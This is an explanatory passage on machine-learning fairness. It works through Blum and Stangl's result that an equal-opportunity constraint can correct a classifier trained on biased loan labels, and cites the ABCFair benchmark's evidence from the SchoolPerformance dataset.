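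A fairness constraint can also correct a model trained on biased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) assumes that the best classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each. Suppose it approves 60% of each group with an error rate of 10%, but the records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Then only 45% of the people it approves in group B are recorded as repaying. A model trained to match the records will refuse everyone in group B, and its real error rate there will be 58%.

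Equal opportunity prevents this. The model must approve the same share of recorded repayers in both groups, so if it refuses everyone in B, it must also refuse every recorded repayer in A. If the groups are the same size, that adds far more recorded errors than it avoids, and among models that meet the requirement, the one with the fewest recorded errors is also the most accurate on the true labels. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for a wide range of biases, provided the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough.

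Other requirements are less robust, because the best classifier can appear to violate them when the data is biased. In this example, many recorded defaulters in B actually repaid, so the best classifier approves 46% of recorded defaulters in B but only 14% in A, which violates equalized odds. If half of B's repayers were missing from the data instead of mislabelled, it would approve 60% of A but only 46% of the remaining people in B, which would violate demographic parity. Neither bias changes the share of recorded repayers the classifier approves.

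These results assume unlimited data and equal true repayment rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal true rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates.

Testing the argument on real data requires both biased and unbiased labels for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, uses one such dataset, SchoolPerformance. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels. On the unbiased labels, accuracy rose as fairness improved, and the methods with the best trade-off on biased labels did worse. This is direct evidence that improving fairness can appear to reduce accuracy when it actually increases it, but it comes from a single dataset.
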